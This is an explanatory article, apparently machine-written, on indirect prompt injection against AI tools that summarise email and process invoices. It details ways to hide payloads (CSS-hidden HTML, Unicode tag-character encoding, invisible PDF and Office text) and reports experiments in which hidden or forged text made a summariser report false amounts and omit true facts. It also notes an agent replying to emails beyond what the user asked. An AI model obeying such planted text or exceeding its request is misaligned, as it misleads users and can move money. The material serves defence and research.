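# Indirect prompt injection in AI tools that process invoices, email and other business documents

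## How AI tools read documents written by outsiders

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The attacker places text in material the model will read, such as an email or an invoice, so that the model follows the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. Security specialists call this text the payload. The attacker only needs a way to get a document to the model, not a password or access to the victim's computers.

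Many businesses now use language models to summarise email, copy figures from invoices into accounting software and route paperwork, and outsiders write much of that material. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, cite an estimate of 550 billion invoices a year, and their study shows why companies want language models to process them. Older extraction software depended heavily on layout. On a collection of Spanish electricity bills, an earlier statistical classifier reached 91.86% precision on templates from its training data and 67.20% on new ones. A language model works from what the words mean, so a new supplier's unfamiliar layout causes less trouble. Indirect prompt injection exploits this flexibility, because the model can also interpret instructions that an outsider has written into a document.

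### One supplier email, step by step

For example, a packaging supplier might email a PDF invoice to a furniture maker. A clerk in the accounts department might then ask an AI assistant connected to the shared mailbox to summarise the morning's supplier mail and prepare any invoices for payment.

The mail server accepts the message, as it would accept one from nearly anyone who knows the address. The message contains headers giving the sender, subject and date, a body usually written in HTML (the formatting language of web pages), and the attached file.

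Software then has to turn the bundle into text. Gómez and Sánchez converted each PDF to Markdown, a plain-text format that preserves headings and tables. Their converter missed words in page margins, images and graphics, so the model didn't receive some fields. The text that software extracts from a file (the raw text) can therefore differ from what a person sees on opening it (the rendered text). An attacker can exploit the opposite mismatch by including words that reach the model but that no human reader sees. Some newer models skip the conversion and process the page as an image.

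Next the developer's software assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for one answer: the developer's instructions, the user's request and the documents. Gómez and Sánchez used a system prompt that told the model to act as an extraction assistant and answer in JSON, a structured format that other programs can parse. The user prompt then contained the task, the text of the invoice and a list of the fields to fill in, each with a short description. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a simpler tool, an email summariser that Ben Gibney built for a laboratory test in August 2026. Its developer instructions were two sentences long. An Outlook add-in reads the message, a script joins the headers and body into one string and sends it to the model, and the add-in displays the reply.

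Software converts all these parts into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model calculates a likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that even a chat between distinct speakers "is still just a sequence of tokens". Special markers, which are also tokens, indicate where each message starts and whose it is meant to be. The layout that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models has five roles. If instructions conflict, the model is supposed to rank them in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

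If the clerk had wanted only a summary, the process would end here. Preparing a payment requires an agent, a model that can take actions through tools. The agent acts by making a tool call, a structured request that makes other software act. In OpenAI's layout, the developer's message lists the available tools and the inputs each one accepts. The model writes a tool's name, fills in the inputs, and then produces a marker that signals the surrounding software to stop and run the tool. In OpenAI's example, the model writes the name of a forecast function and the city of San Francisco, ordinary software looks up the forecast, and the result goes into the sequence as a new message. The model then processes the whole sequence again, including the new message.

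For the furniture maker, the tool might draft a payment, with inputs for supplier, amount and account number. The model writes a short piece of text without contacting the bank itself, and a payment program treats that text as a request from the company.

An invoice's influence on the model depends partly on where it appears in the input. If the agent opens the mailbox with a tool, the email comes back as tool output, the lowest of OpenAI's five ranks. A developer who pastes the invoice into the user prompt, as Gómez and Sánchez did, gives an outsider's text the same rank as the user's. The software surrounding the model assigns these labels, and trained models tend to give more influence to text with a privileged label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of that software, therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement.

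### Why a model has no sure way to tell data from commands

Current models do not enforce labels the way an operating system enforces file permissions, so labels cannot reliably keep instructions and data apart. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a different design, points out that ordinary models use the same embeddings for instructions and data. The word "pay" enters the model as the same numbers whether it comes from the clerk's request or the supplier's footnote.

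Models have to learn the distinction through training. Developers first train them to follow instructions, then to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes how its models should behave, including a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction an authority level. According to *When Context Gets Root*, ordinary training conversations also reinforce this ranking, because the replies in them almost always follow the system message. The resulting habit is strong but can fail on inputs unlike those in training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations of commercial models in which the ranking proved brittle.

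Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause of prompt injection inside models. They built probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it is assigning to a piece of text. To stop the probes from learning style, they trained them on identical passages of web text wrapped in each of the five role labels in turn. They then ran a probe on a short conversation about gardening under different labels and found that style overrode the labels. Passages written like the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's.

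The same measure predicted whether attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model follows the payload's instructions) rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where it measured the most.

Crude injected commands usually fail against recent models. When Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page containing a plain planted command, the command succeeded in 0 to 2% of runs on every OpenAI model they tried except the smaller of the two gpt-oss models, where the rate was 26%. These odds favour the defender when there is a single message, but less so when a company receives thousands of messages from people who pay nothing to send another.

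### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was given a sentence to translate that contained a contrary order, and followed the order. Willison argued that this was a security flaw because developers were building products by joining fixed instructions to whatever text a user supplied. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied automatically to any mention of remote work, and strangers soon made it post things its owners had never intended.

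In direct injection, the attacker is the person giving the model its input, such as a user trying to get a chatbot to break its rules. In indirect injection, the attacker writes something that another person's model later reads, and the user is usually the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who makes an ordinary request for a model to score a CV, unaware that the candidate has hidden a line in it asking for approval.

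Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and gave it its name. They described how an attacker can leave a payload on a web page for a search tool to retrieve, email it to an assistant or an automated spam filter, or trick a user into pasting it. They tested attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's live search assistant, and on a mock assistant they built that could search the web, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes. In one demonstration, a single email caused the mock assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the payload to them, whose own assistants could then read it.

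These demonstrations used 2023 models and reported no success rates, so they show that the attack is possible but don't show how often it would work today. Two of the observations still matter for a business. The payload often only had to state a goal, and the model worked out the steps. The attack also took little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model, compared with other attacks on machine-learning systems.

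Criminals have since tried this with invoices. In October 2026, the email-security company Sublime Security described an invoice-fraud campaign that included payloads for email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) puts the fake invoices at around $88,000.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison's post compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack familiar to most security staff. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by joining a fixed command to text a visitor has typed into a form, such as a username. An attacker can enter a username with punctuation that ends the query early, followed by another command, and the database runs both the query and the added command. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the username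 separately. The database then treats the username as a value, whatever it contains.

Willison hoped for an interface that would take instructions through one input and data through another. One OpenAI model of the time already accepted the two separately, but injection through the data input still worked. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection" in a blog post, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In an April 2023 update to the first post, he said that separating the inputs was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture of language models.

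Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the NCSC suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, now considers the comparison dangerous because it can undermine the defences that developers choose. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. In a language model, "there is only ever 'next token'". Screening for attacks, training models to rank instructions and marking out the data all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

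David C prefers to describe the language model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable" one and tells organisations to plan for the risk that remains. That may mean not using a model where they cannot tolerate that risk.

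*ASIDE* tries to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model by rotating the embeddings of data, so that the same word enters as different numbers depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document. Models built this way scored better on a test of separation, even without special safety training. That is a reason to read the NCSC's "may never" as a judgement about present technology. But a better score is still much weaker than the rule a parameterised query provides, which holds for every input.

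Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that separating instructions from data is the right aim, because business email is full of requests that the recipient should act on. In one of their examples, someone emails to request a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no disguised command, but the claimed approval may be false. An assistant that ignores everything in such emails will also ignore genuine approvals.

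In one test of how a model handles ordinary requests, an email assistant had a tool for sending mail, and the user asked only for a summary. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, still replied to 49.8% of emails containing a plain request, and to 54.0% of those in which the sender also claimed some authority for it. The model had some latitude, because the developer's instructions permitted action where appropriate and some of the emails said that an automated reply would be fine. It is also an older model. Still, it did more than its user had asked about half the time, in response to emails that contained none of the stock phrases of an attack.

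Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally from cases like these that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true, and the agent cannot distinguish it from a true one. This argument assumes that the agent has nothing to check the claim against. For a refund or a change of bank details, a company often has the department head's telephone number or a vendor master file, its own record of suppliers and their bank details. The problem is much harder to avoid for the many small claims that nobody records.

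### Who the attacker is and what each goal requires

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. The threat model for the furniture maker's assistant is as follows.

| | In the supplier-email case | What the system must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can send a document, including a real supplier or a total stranger | An inbox, upload form or portal that feeds the model |
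| What the attacker knows | Perhaps only that the company is likely to use AI on its mail; repeated attempts may reveal more | Nothing |
| What the attacker cannot touch | The developer's instructions, the user's request, the model itself, the company's software and its vendor master file | Nothing; the attacker works through the document alone |
| Goal: a false output | A summary with the wrong amount or due date | A person or program that relies on the answer |
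| Goal: leaked data | Exfiltration: private mail or records reach someone who should not have them | Private data within the model's reach, and a route out |
| Goal: an unauthorised action | A drafted payment, a forwarded email, an altered record | A tool that can do it, and no check that stops the call |

Even if only its owner can message an AI assistant, the emails, documents and attachments it reads can carry hostile instructions, according to the documentation for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent.

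The right-hand column shows why a plain summariser is exposed to fewer harms than an agent. Gibney's summariser could only display text. The planted text still made it report an invoice at more than five times its real amount, but money could move only if someone believed the summary. If the same model can also search the mailbox and send mail, an attacker can use a payload to target data they have never seen. If it has a payment tool, the error may lead to a payment without a human acting on it.

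David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. The article also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The furniture maker would not let an unknown supplier operate its payment software, so under this rule a model reading that supplier's invoice could not operate it either.

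## How text in a document reaches the model but not the human reader

A person and a language model usually read the same file through different software. The person's mail program or PDF viewer draws a page, and it shrinks, covers or leaves out text as the file's formatting specifies. The model receives raw text from an extractor, a program that often ignores the formatting and collects all the text it finds, including text the person can't see. Neither program is necessarily at fault, because file formats store text separately from its appearance partly so that other software can search a document, copy from it or read it aloud.

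The furniture maker's clerk would have little chance of noticing any extra words, because AI tools do not normally show users the raw text.

### HTML styled to be invisible

An HTML email can contain text hidden with CSS, the style rules that control its appearance. A rule can set text to size zero, match its colour to the background, make it transparent, switch off its display, place it far off the screen or clip it to a box with no area. The mail program applies the rule, so the reader doesn't see the text. A simple script that deletes the HTML tags also deletes the rule, which is inside a tag, but keeps the hidden text and passes it to the model.

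Most people known to hide text in email this way have been trying to fool spam filters. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, monitored the practice from March 2024 to July 2025. One fake PayPal message contained a sentence in one-pixel type about an order. A phishing email in English contained invisible French words that confused Microsoft's language detection. Legitimate senders use the same techniques, for example to hide tracking images, or to include separate layouts for phones and desktop screens and display only one. Talos found hidden content much more often in spam than in ordinary mail.

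Hidden text can also change how a model classifies a message. Cisco Talos gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the HTML source of a phishing email, and the model labelled it a request for action, which matched what a recipient would see. Adding a little hidden text changed the label to scheduling a meeting.

An HTML sanitiser removes much of this material by parsing the message and deleting elements that would not display. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested one on a system that retrieves web pages and gives them to a model, using 6,200 pages in the style of social media. The prompt already told the model to ignore instructions in the pages. Sanitising cut the attack success rate from 34.0% to 12.3% for text in hidden HTML elements, from 30.1% to 9.8% for text positioned off the screen, and from 27.8% to 11.1% for alt text, the image descriptions that screen readers speak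 aloud. The rate for ARIA labels, another accessibility feature, barely changed, from 9.6% to 9.3%. The models were older open ones such as Llama 3, so the reductions are more informative than the absolute rates.

### Unicode tag characters

A sanitiser that checks styles will miss text written in characters that are themselves invisible. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block of "tag" characters that mirror ASCII, the older set of English letters, digits and punctuation. The block was meant for labelling the language of a text and is now largely obsolete. Most fonts draw nothing for these characters.

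To convert a letter, software adds 0xE0000 to its ASCII value, where "0x" marks a number written in base 16. The letter "A" is 0x41, so its tag character is U+E0041. The word "CHAIR" becomes:

| Letter | ASCII value | Tag character |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0x43 | U+E0043 |
| H | 0x48 | U+E0048 |
| A | 0x41 | U+E0041 |
| I | 0x49 | U+E0049 |
| R | 0x52 | U+E0052 |

Subtracting 0xE0000 from each code point recovers the word. Someone could put these five characters between two words of an email without changing how it looks, but software that copies the email's text would copy them too.

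Ordinary text extraction keeps tag characters unless a developer adds a step to remove them. In July 2025 the security blog Embrace The Red reported to Amazon that the company's coding assistant passed them unfiltered to the underlying Claude model, and Amazon reported a fix the next month. According to the blog's post *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Anthropic did not plan to filter the characters itself, and OpenAI was the only provider known to remove them before text reached its models, so developers using other providers' models had to do the filtering.

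A model that receives invisible characters does not necessarily act on them. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) asked five OpenAI and Anthropic models trivia questions, most of which contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer, and collected 8,308 responses. Some instructions used tag characters, and others spelled out each letter in binary with two zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Graves also varied whether the model could run Python code and whether the system prompt gave it hints about the encoding.

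With neither code nor hints, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With code alone, the rate was between 0 and 11%. With both, Claude Opus 4 followed every harmlessly worded instruction hidden in tag characters, while GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Graves suggests that the models differ because the two companies' models split text into tokens differently. OpenAI's filtering, as Embrace The Red describes it, would be a simpler explanation for GPT-5.2's near-zero rate on tag characters.

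The low figures are closer to the furniture maker's situation, because a supplier cannot write the system prompt. A supplier can still put a hint in the document. In the Amazon demonstration, a short visible phrase asking the assistant to decode what followed made the attack more reliable, but the phrase would look odd to a human reader. The models Graves tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones will probably decode such text more easily, according to Embrace The Red.

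Filters meant to remove tag characters can fail in several ways. Developers often clean text with NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure that converts variant forms of a character to a common one. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out that NFKC leaves tag characters in place, so a filter has to delete the whole range explicitly. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes another problem in Java, which stores each tag character as two halves. If one pair sits inside another, deleting the inner pair joins the outer halves into a new tag character. AWS repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, and also removes stray halves.

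A filter for the tag block also misses other invisible characters. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* shows that any two of them can encode any text, with one standing for 0 and the other for 1. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in three kinds of display and found 130 that had no visible effect. Deleting all of them would damage legitimate text, because some Indian scripts and many emoji need zero-width characters. Broad cleaning still helps. When Guo and Wei combined NFKC normalisation with the removal of control characters, attacks using zero-width text fell from 23.2% to 7.8%, whereas HTML sanitising left them at 23.0%.

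### Microsoft's 2026 telemetry

In September 2026 Microsoft published measurements showing how easily hidden characters can mislead people searching for attacks on AI. Its researchers wrote a hunting signature, a search rule for email, to find instructions hidden in tag characters. The first version matched any message containing a tag character, so it kept catching harmless messages with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. Unicode builds each of these emoji from a black flag, invisible tag characters that spell a region code ("gbwls" for Wales), and a closing tag. After the researchers excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and people testing or forwarding examples.

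The signature matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Weekday volumes then ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million, peaking on 26 February, and had dropped by roughly 80% by late March. Matches almost stopped every weekend, a pattern typical of scheduled bulk mail. The high volume ended after 15 May, though a low level continued into June.

The messages were phishing emails offering business loans and credit lines. About 96% of the flagged volume came from finance-themed sender domains, 148 of them on the first day. The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform, and inserted an invisible tag space inside words such as "funding". Recipients still saw "funding", but a filter searching for that exact word would find "fun" and "ding" separated by the tag space. The sampled messages contained no instructions to an AI.

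The sixtyfold overnight increase in signature matches came from a spam campaign with a new way of splitting words, not from a rise in prompt injections. Hidden characters alone do not show an attack on a model. An investigator has to decode them and check whether they spell anything, which a single tag space does not.

Unicode tag characters are a useful warning sign in email, where they rarely have an innocent purpose other than encoding the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. Microsoft recommends stripping them before any filter searches the text and before an AI assistant receives it, which counters their use both to evade filters and to hide instructions to the assistant. In one email campaign that used these characters, other layers of Microsoft's protection, such as sender reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on them.

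### PDF text that the viewer does not show

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands that choose a font, move to a position and paint a series of character codes. A viewer carries out these commands, but many text extractors only collect the character codes and don't check whether the painted text would be visible.

In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) built 25 kinds of PDF in which the displayed text differs from the extracted text. They tested these files on ten programs that can both display and extract text, including Adobe Acrobat and the open-source library MuPDF. The table gives the results for the most familiar hiding methods.

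| How the PDF hides the text | Programs that extracted it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Type too small to see | 10 |
| Fully transparent text | 10 |
| White text on a white page | 9 |
| Text covered by a shape | 9 |
| Text in a layer that is switched off | 6 |
| Text positioned off the page | 3 |

Two common extraction libraries, PyPDF and PDFMiner, included all of this hidden text in their output. OpenDataLoader, an extractor with built-in protection against prompt injection, removed tiny text and switched-off layers but let through white, transparent and off-page text.

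Text that one pipeline drops may still reach a model through another. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, notes that the widely used program pdftotext ignores switched-off layers and text outside the page's outer boundary, while ChatGPT still received both.

Liu and Ming then tested seven commercial AI services in March 2026, using hidden or altered text that contained false claims. They asked each service for a summary or a short answer, and counted a method as successful if the false content appeared in at least one of ten attempts. Every service failed on at least 12 of the 25 methods, and GPT-5.4 failed on 21. Most of the successful methods worked in eight or more of the ten attempts. No false claim appeared in 1,260 control runs without the altered PDF features. Because the text contained claims rather than commands, the tests show that the models treated it as part of the document, but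 not how often a model would obey a hidden instruction.

The results depended more on the software that prepared the PDF than on the model's ability. Three Anthropic models of very different strength failed on the same 15 methods. GPT-5.5 failed on three fewer methods than GPT-5.4 because it no longer reported off-page text or two kinds of text that had been shrunk to almost nothing.

Some of the 25 methods use no hidden text, so deleting hidden text does not stop them. A PDF font can store the shapes it draws separately from the characters that software should copy. If the two disagree, the page can show one word while the extractor returns another. Other files store columns in a different order from the one in which a person reads them.

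Converting a PDF to plain text often removes the evidence that something was hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) measured this effect using 29,322 generated PDFs, a third of them with hidden payloads. PromptGuard, a classifier that judges the wording, caught only 25% of the payloads when given the extracted text. A detector that also used the PDF's drawing commands missed 2 of 973 payloads and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. However, all the PDFs were synthetic single pages, and the detector did worse than chance at ranking one unfamiliar type of attack, in which the payload is spread through the text as an acrostic. A company that wants to detect hidden text needs to check for it before conversion and keep the original file.

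### Comments, notes and metadata

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP archives containing many smaller files. The main text is in one, and comments, speaker notes, footers and properties such as the title may be in others. Extractors, the programs that pull text from these files for the model, differ in which parts they read. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) placed unique marker words throughout test files and ran ten popular extractors on them. At least one extractor passed on text from 19 places that a person would not see in the normal view. The converter markitdown, for example, included speaker notes, hidden slides, image descriptions and text placed beyond the edge of a slide.

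An extractor that reads only the main body avoids some of this material, but it also loses visible content. Two of the Word extractors dropped headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. More than half of the 1,000 real Word documents in Li's sample had text in a footer, where a supplier might print payment terms.

In October 2026, Li tested eight AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. One Word file contained a false claim about a security certificate in hidden text. Five products, including Claude's chat assistant, repeated the claim in all ten attempts, while ChatGPT and Google's coding agent Antigravity never did. Claude Code, a coding agent from the same company as Claude, repeated it only twice. It tended to unpack the file and inspect its parts instead of relying on a standard conversion.

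Li's survey of real files, like Microsoft's telemetry, is a reason not to treat hidden content as proof of bad intent. Hidden text appeared in 7% of the Word documents and hidden sheets in 6% of the spreadsheets. Speaker notes appeared in 71% of the presentations, so an alarm that went off for every one would be useless.

Li's proposed defence, Prism, works out what Office would display and gives the model only that. It applies the file format's rules, which takes about half a millisecond per document, and renders the page only when the rules don't determine the layout. On 28 new attack files, three current models gave wrong answers in all 84 trials with ordinary extraction and in none with Prism. Prism also applies number formats. A spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 and display $1,000, because Excel lets users show figures in thousands, and most extractors return the stored number. When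 Li asked Claude Opus 5.5 for the total due in such a file, it checked the inflated total against the line items, which the extractor had also inflated, and concluded that the total was correct.

Other formats also have metadata and comments. HTML comments do not appear on the displayed page but remain in its source, so a tool that gives a model the source also gives it the comments. Liu and Ming's scanner for suspicious PDFs missed a payload in the file's metadata because they had designed it to look for differences in page text.

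### Text inside images, and OCR of the displayed page

Conversely, a person can read text inside an image, but an extractor that collects stored characters misses it, as Gómez and Sánchez's converter did with their electricity bills. Such text reaches the model if the software applies optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of words into characters, or if the model receives the page as an image. A company that accepts scanned invoices has to use one of these methods.

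OCR can also serve as a defence. The software renders the page as a person would see it and gives the model only the words it recognises in the image.

| Material in the document | Ordinary text extraction | OCR of the displayed page |
|---|---|---|
| White, tiny, transparent or off-page text | Usually passes it on | Removes most of it, but may read very faint text |
| Tag and zero-width characters | Passes them on unless a filter deletes them | Removes them, since nothing appears on the page |
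| Comments, notes and metadata | Depends on the extractor | Removes them unless the page displays them |
| Words inside an image | Misses them | Passes them on |
| A payload in plain view | Passes it on | Passes it on |

OCR software can read text that people can't see. Murray found that Tesseract, a common OCR program, could read text one shade away from pure white on a white page. His tool reduces the problem by blurring low-contrast areas first. The software must also read the image of the page. In one of Li's tests, half-point type got past a checker that rendered the page as a PDF but then read the PDF's text layer instead.

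OCR is slow, which discourages companies from using it on everything. Liu and Ming found that drawing a PDF's pages and running OCR on them took more than 20 seconds, while their scanner took less than 0.3 seconds. Companies may therefore process long documents differently. None of their 25 methods worked on Gemini's web chat in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, as would be expected if it were reading page images. At 120 pages, with the altered page at the end, 21 of the 25 worked. Users received no notice of any change in processing.

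Murray's tool reduces OCR by first searching the extracted text for phrases that resemble known payloads, then checking only those passages against the page image. It raised 3 false alarms on 3,257 conference papers and found the hidden text in all 113 real documents known to contain it, most of them CVs. But Murray had found most of those documents by searching the web for well-known attack phrases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tool detects payloads in unfamiliar words. Even with less OCR, the tool took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper.

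Neither OCR nor stripping removes visible instructions. Guo and Wei combined HTML sanitising and Unicode cleaning with a prompt that made the model cite its sources, which cut the average attack success rate from 24.9% to 4.7%. In a separate test on real web pages, payloads revised to be harder to stop succeeded 5.4% of the time against the same defences. Of the attacks that still worked after cleaning, 49% were commands in the ordinary body text. A clerk who has too much mail to read and asks for a summary may never look at them.

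## Summaries that tell the reader something false

Even a summariser with no tools can misreport a document to someone who then acts on the summary. If the furniture maker's clerk reads only the summary of a supplier's email, a false amount or date there does as much harm as one in the email itself. The clerk may approve the wrong payment or turn up to a meeting on the wrong day. Anyone who opened the email would see the correct details, so the attack depends on people reading the summary instead of the original, as they are meant to.

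### Forcepoint's August 2026 experiment

Gibney built the Outlook summariser described earlier for an experiment at the security company Forcepoint, using invented data in a disposable Microsoft account. The add-in's script sent each message to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. The system had no safeguards to screen the email, remove hidden text or warn the model that a message might contain instructions.

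Gibney prepared two versions of a business email about an invoice, which looked almost identical in Outlook. The second version also contained a 472-character payload in white, size-zero type, so a reader saw 537 characters while the model received 1,009. In the payload, Gibney described the visible message as out of date, supplied a different amount and date, and instructed the model not to mention the payload or the earlier version. The only visible sign of the payload was some extra white space above the sign-off, which Gibney says an attacker could easily avoid.

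Outlook offered little protection. Its compose window strips most styles that hide text when someone pastes content into it, but the styles survived when a program sent the message, and Outlook did not remove them from incoming messages.

Gibney put each version through the summariser ten times, having decided beforehand what to look for in the results.

| What the summary contained | Clean email | Email with the payload |
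|---|---|---|
| The false amount, EUR 46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The false date and time, 3 September at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The contact named in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The true deadline, 21 August | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false facts completely replaced the true ones, so the summaries contained no contradiction that might have made a reader open the email. None of the summaries mentioned the payload. Except in the first run, they arrived slightly sooner than the clean summaries, probably because they were shorter.

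This is strong evidence that the payload caused the error. The figure EUR 46,200 appeared nowhere else in the email, and the model never produced it from the clean version. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often such attacks would work, since Gibney tested one email, one payload and one model.

The ten successful runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because Gibney set the model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At 0 the model always picks the likeliest token, so repeated runs on the same email are nearly identical. If the runs had been independent, ten successes out of ten would have made a success rate much below 74% unlikely, since an attack that works 74% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

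Gibney acknowledged most of these limits in the original post and called the design the most vulnerable way to build such a system. But Gibney told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that the measurements proved the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions. The experiment can't support that claim because it ran in an isolated laboratory system without the usual safeguards.

### Forged threads without hidden text or commands

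The August payload was both hidden and worded as a command, so the test could not show which of the two mattered. Forcepoint separated them in a follow-up published on 28 September 2026. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Gibney's team built six test emails around a forged message that appeared to belong to the same thread.

The genuine message mentioned a supplier review on 24 August and an unpaid invoice for EUR 8,650. The forged one had its own From, To, Date and Subject lines, and gave the review date as 3 September and the unpaid amount as EUR 46,200. In two of the emails the forged message was in plain view, in two it came after 30 blank lines, and in two it was hidden. One email in each pair also contained a command to the model.

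The summariser processed each email ten times. 三村 (2026) reports in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, a Japanese account of the experiment, that all ten summaries gave the false amount and the false date in every condition, including the one where the forged message was fully visible and contained no command.

The command did make the summaries omit more true facts. The researchers had chosen four in advance, and the summaries omitted all of them in all three conditions with a command, but only half when the forged message came after 30 blank lines without a command. An attacker therefore doesn't need a command to get a false figure into a summary, but a command can remove the details that would make an attentive reader suspicious.

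Gibney attributes the result to the structure of the forged message. Its header lines indicated to the model which information was newer, and in a real thread a later message often does replace an earlier one. The August summariser would have made this kind of forgery easier because it gave the model the genuine headers as ordinary text in the same string as the body. Header lines that a sender typed into the body would have looked much like those from the mail system. Gibney's advice after the August test included keeping headers and body separate, although neither experiment measured how much that helps.

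The follow-up used one mail program and screen layout, with no safeguards. It ran at temperature 0, so its 60 runs amount to roughly one trial of each of six emails. Some commercial products have reported planted falsehoods despite having safeguards. The blog post *Indirect Prompt Injection* (December 2025) describes asking Microsoft Copilot for the key details of a Word document that described good financial results. Copilot reported falling revenue and net profit, because the document also contained a short passage in white one-point type. This was a single demonstration, but Liu and Ming found the same weakness in all seven services they tested with altered PDFs.

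### Prompt injection or ordinary deception?

A visible forged message that contains no command is hard to classify because criminals already use forged threads to deceive people directly. Such a thread can fool a financial controller who has never used an AI summary. Sublime Security's *VIP impersonation* (2026), a rule for detecting fraudulent email, describes invoice scams that include an invented earlier exchange involving a senior figure at the target company. The $88,000 invoice fraud that Sublime found in October 2026 also contained fabricated reply chains, according to Trent.

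Arguably, the model has done what its user wanted here, and the lie is the sender's. The clerk who asks for a summary wants to know what the email says, and an email with a visible forged message does say that the company owes EUR 46,200.

A useful comparison is what a careful person would report after reading the same email on a screen. If the forged message is hidden, that person would report EUR 8,650. The model's answer then depends on text its user can't see, which makes this prompt injection even without a command. If the message is visible and includes a command to leave out the true facts, a careful person would not obey, so a summary that omits them is also a result of injection.

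If the forged text is visible and contains no command, a careful person might accept the new figure too, and the attack is then mostly ordinary deception. Even so, a good human summary would probably mention that the invoice amount had grown more than fivefold between two messages, and a summary that gives only the later figure is a poor one.

Defences that search documents for instructions may catch a crude command, but the visible forged message contains only the kind of dates and amounts found in normal business email. A filter strict enough to block it would also block genuine corrections from suppliers. Forcepoint concluded that searching for hidden text and command-like wording cannot stop every case.

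Two of the other measures Gibney recommended in August might also fail to prevent this. Giving the model only the displayed text would stop the hidden versions of this attack but not the visible ones. Checking the summary against its source might not help either, because software that searches the raw text for EUR 46,200 will find the figure where the attacker put it.

A more promising approach is to check where each piece of text came from (its provenance). Sublime Security's *Link* (2026), another detection rule, looks for plain-text emails that contain a web link and are presented as forwarded messages but have no earlier thread. The rule is narrow, but it tests the sender's claim that the message was forwarded and doesn't depend on finding a command to an AI.

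Software could check for a forged thread in the same way. If the thread includes a supposed earlier email to the clerk, the software can look for that email in the clerk's mailbox. A missing copy would justify a warning but not an automatic block, since people delete mail and forward conversations that the recipient was not part of. To find out whether the supplier is owed EUR 46,200, the company needs to check its purchase order or call a number it already has on file.

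### Summaries that phish the reader

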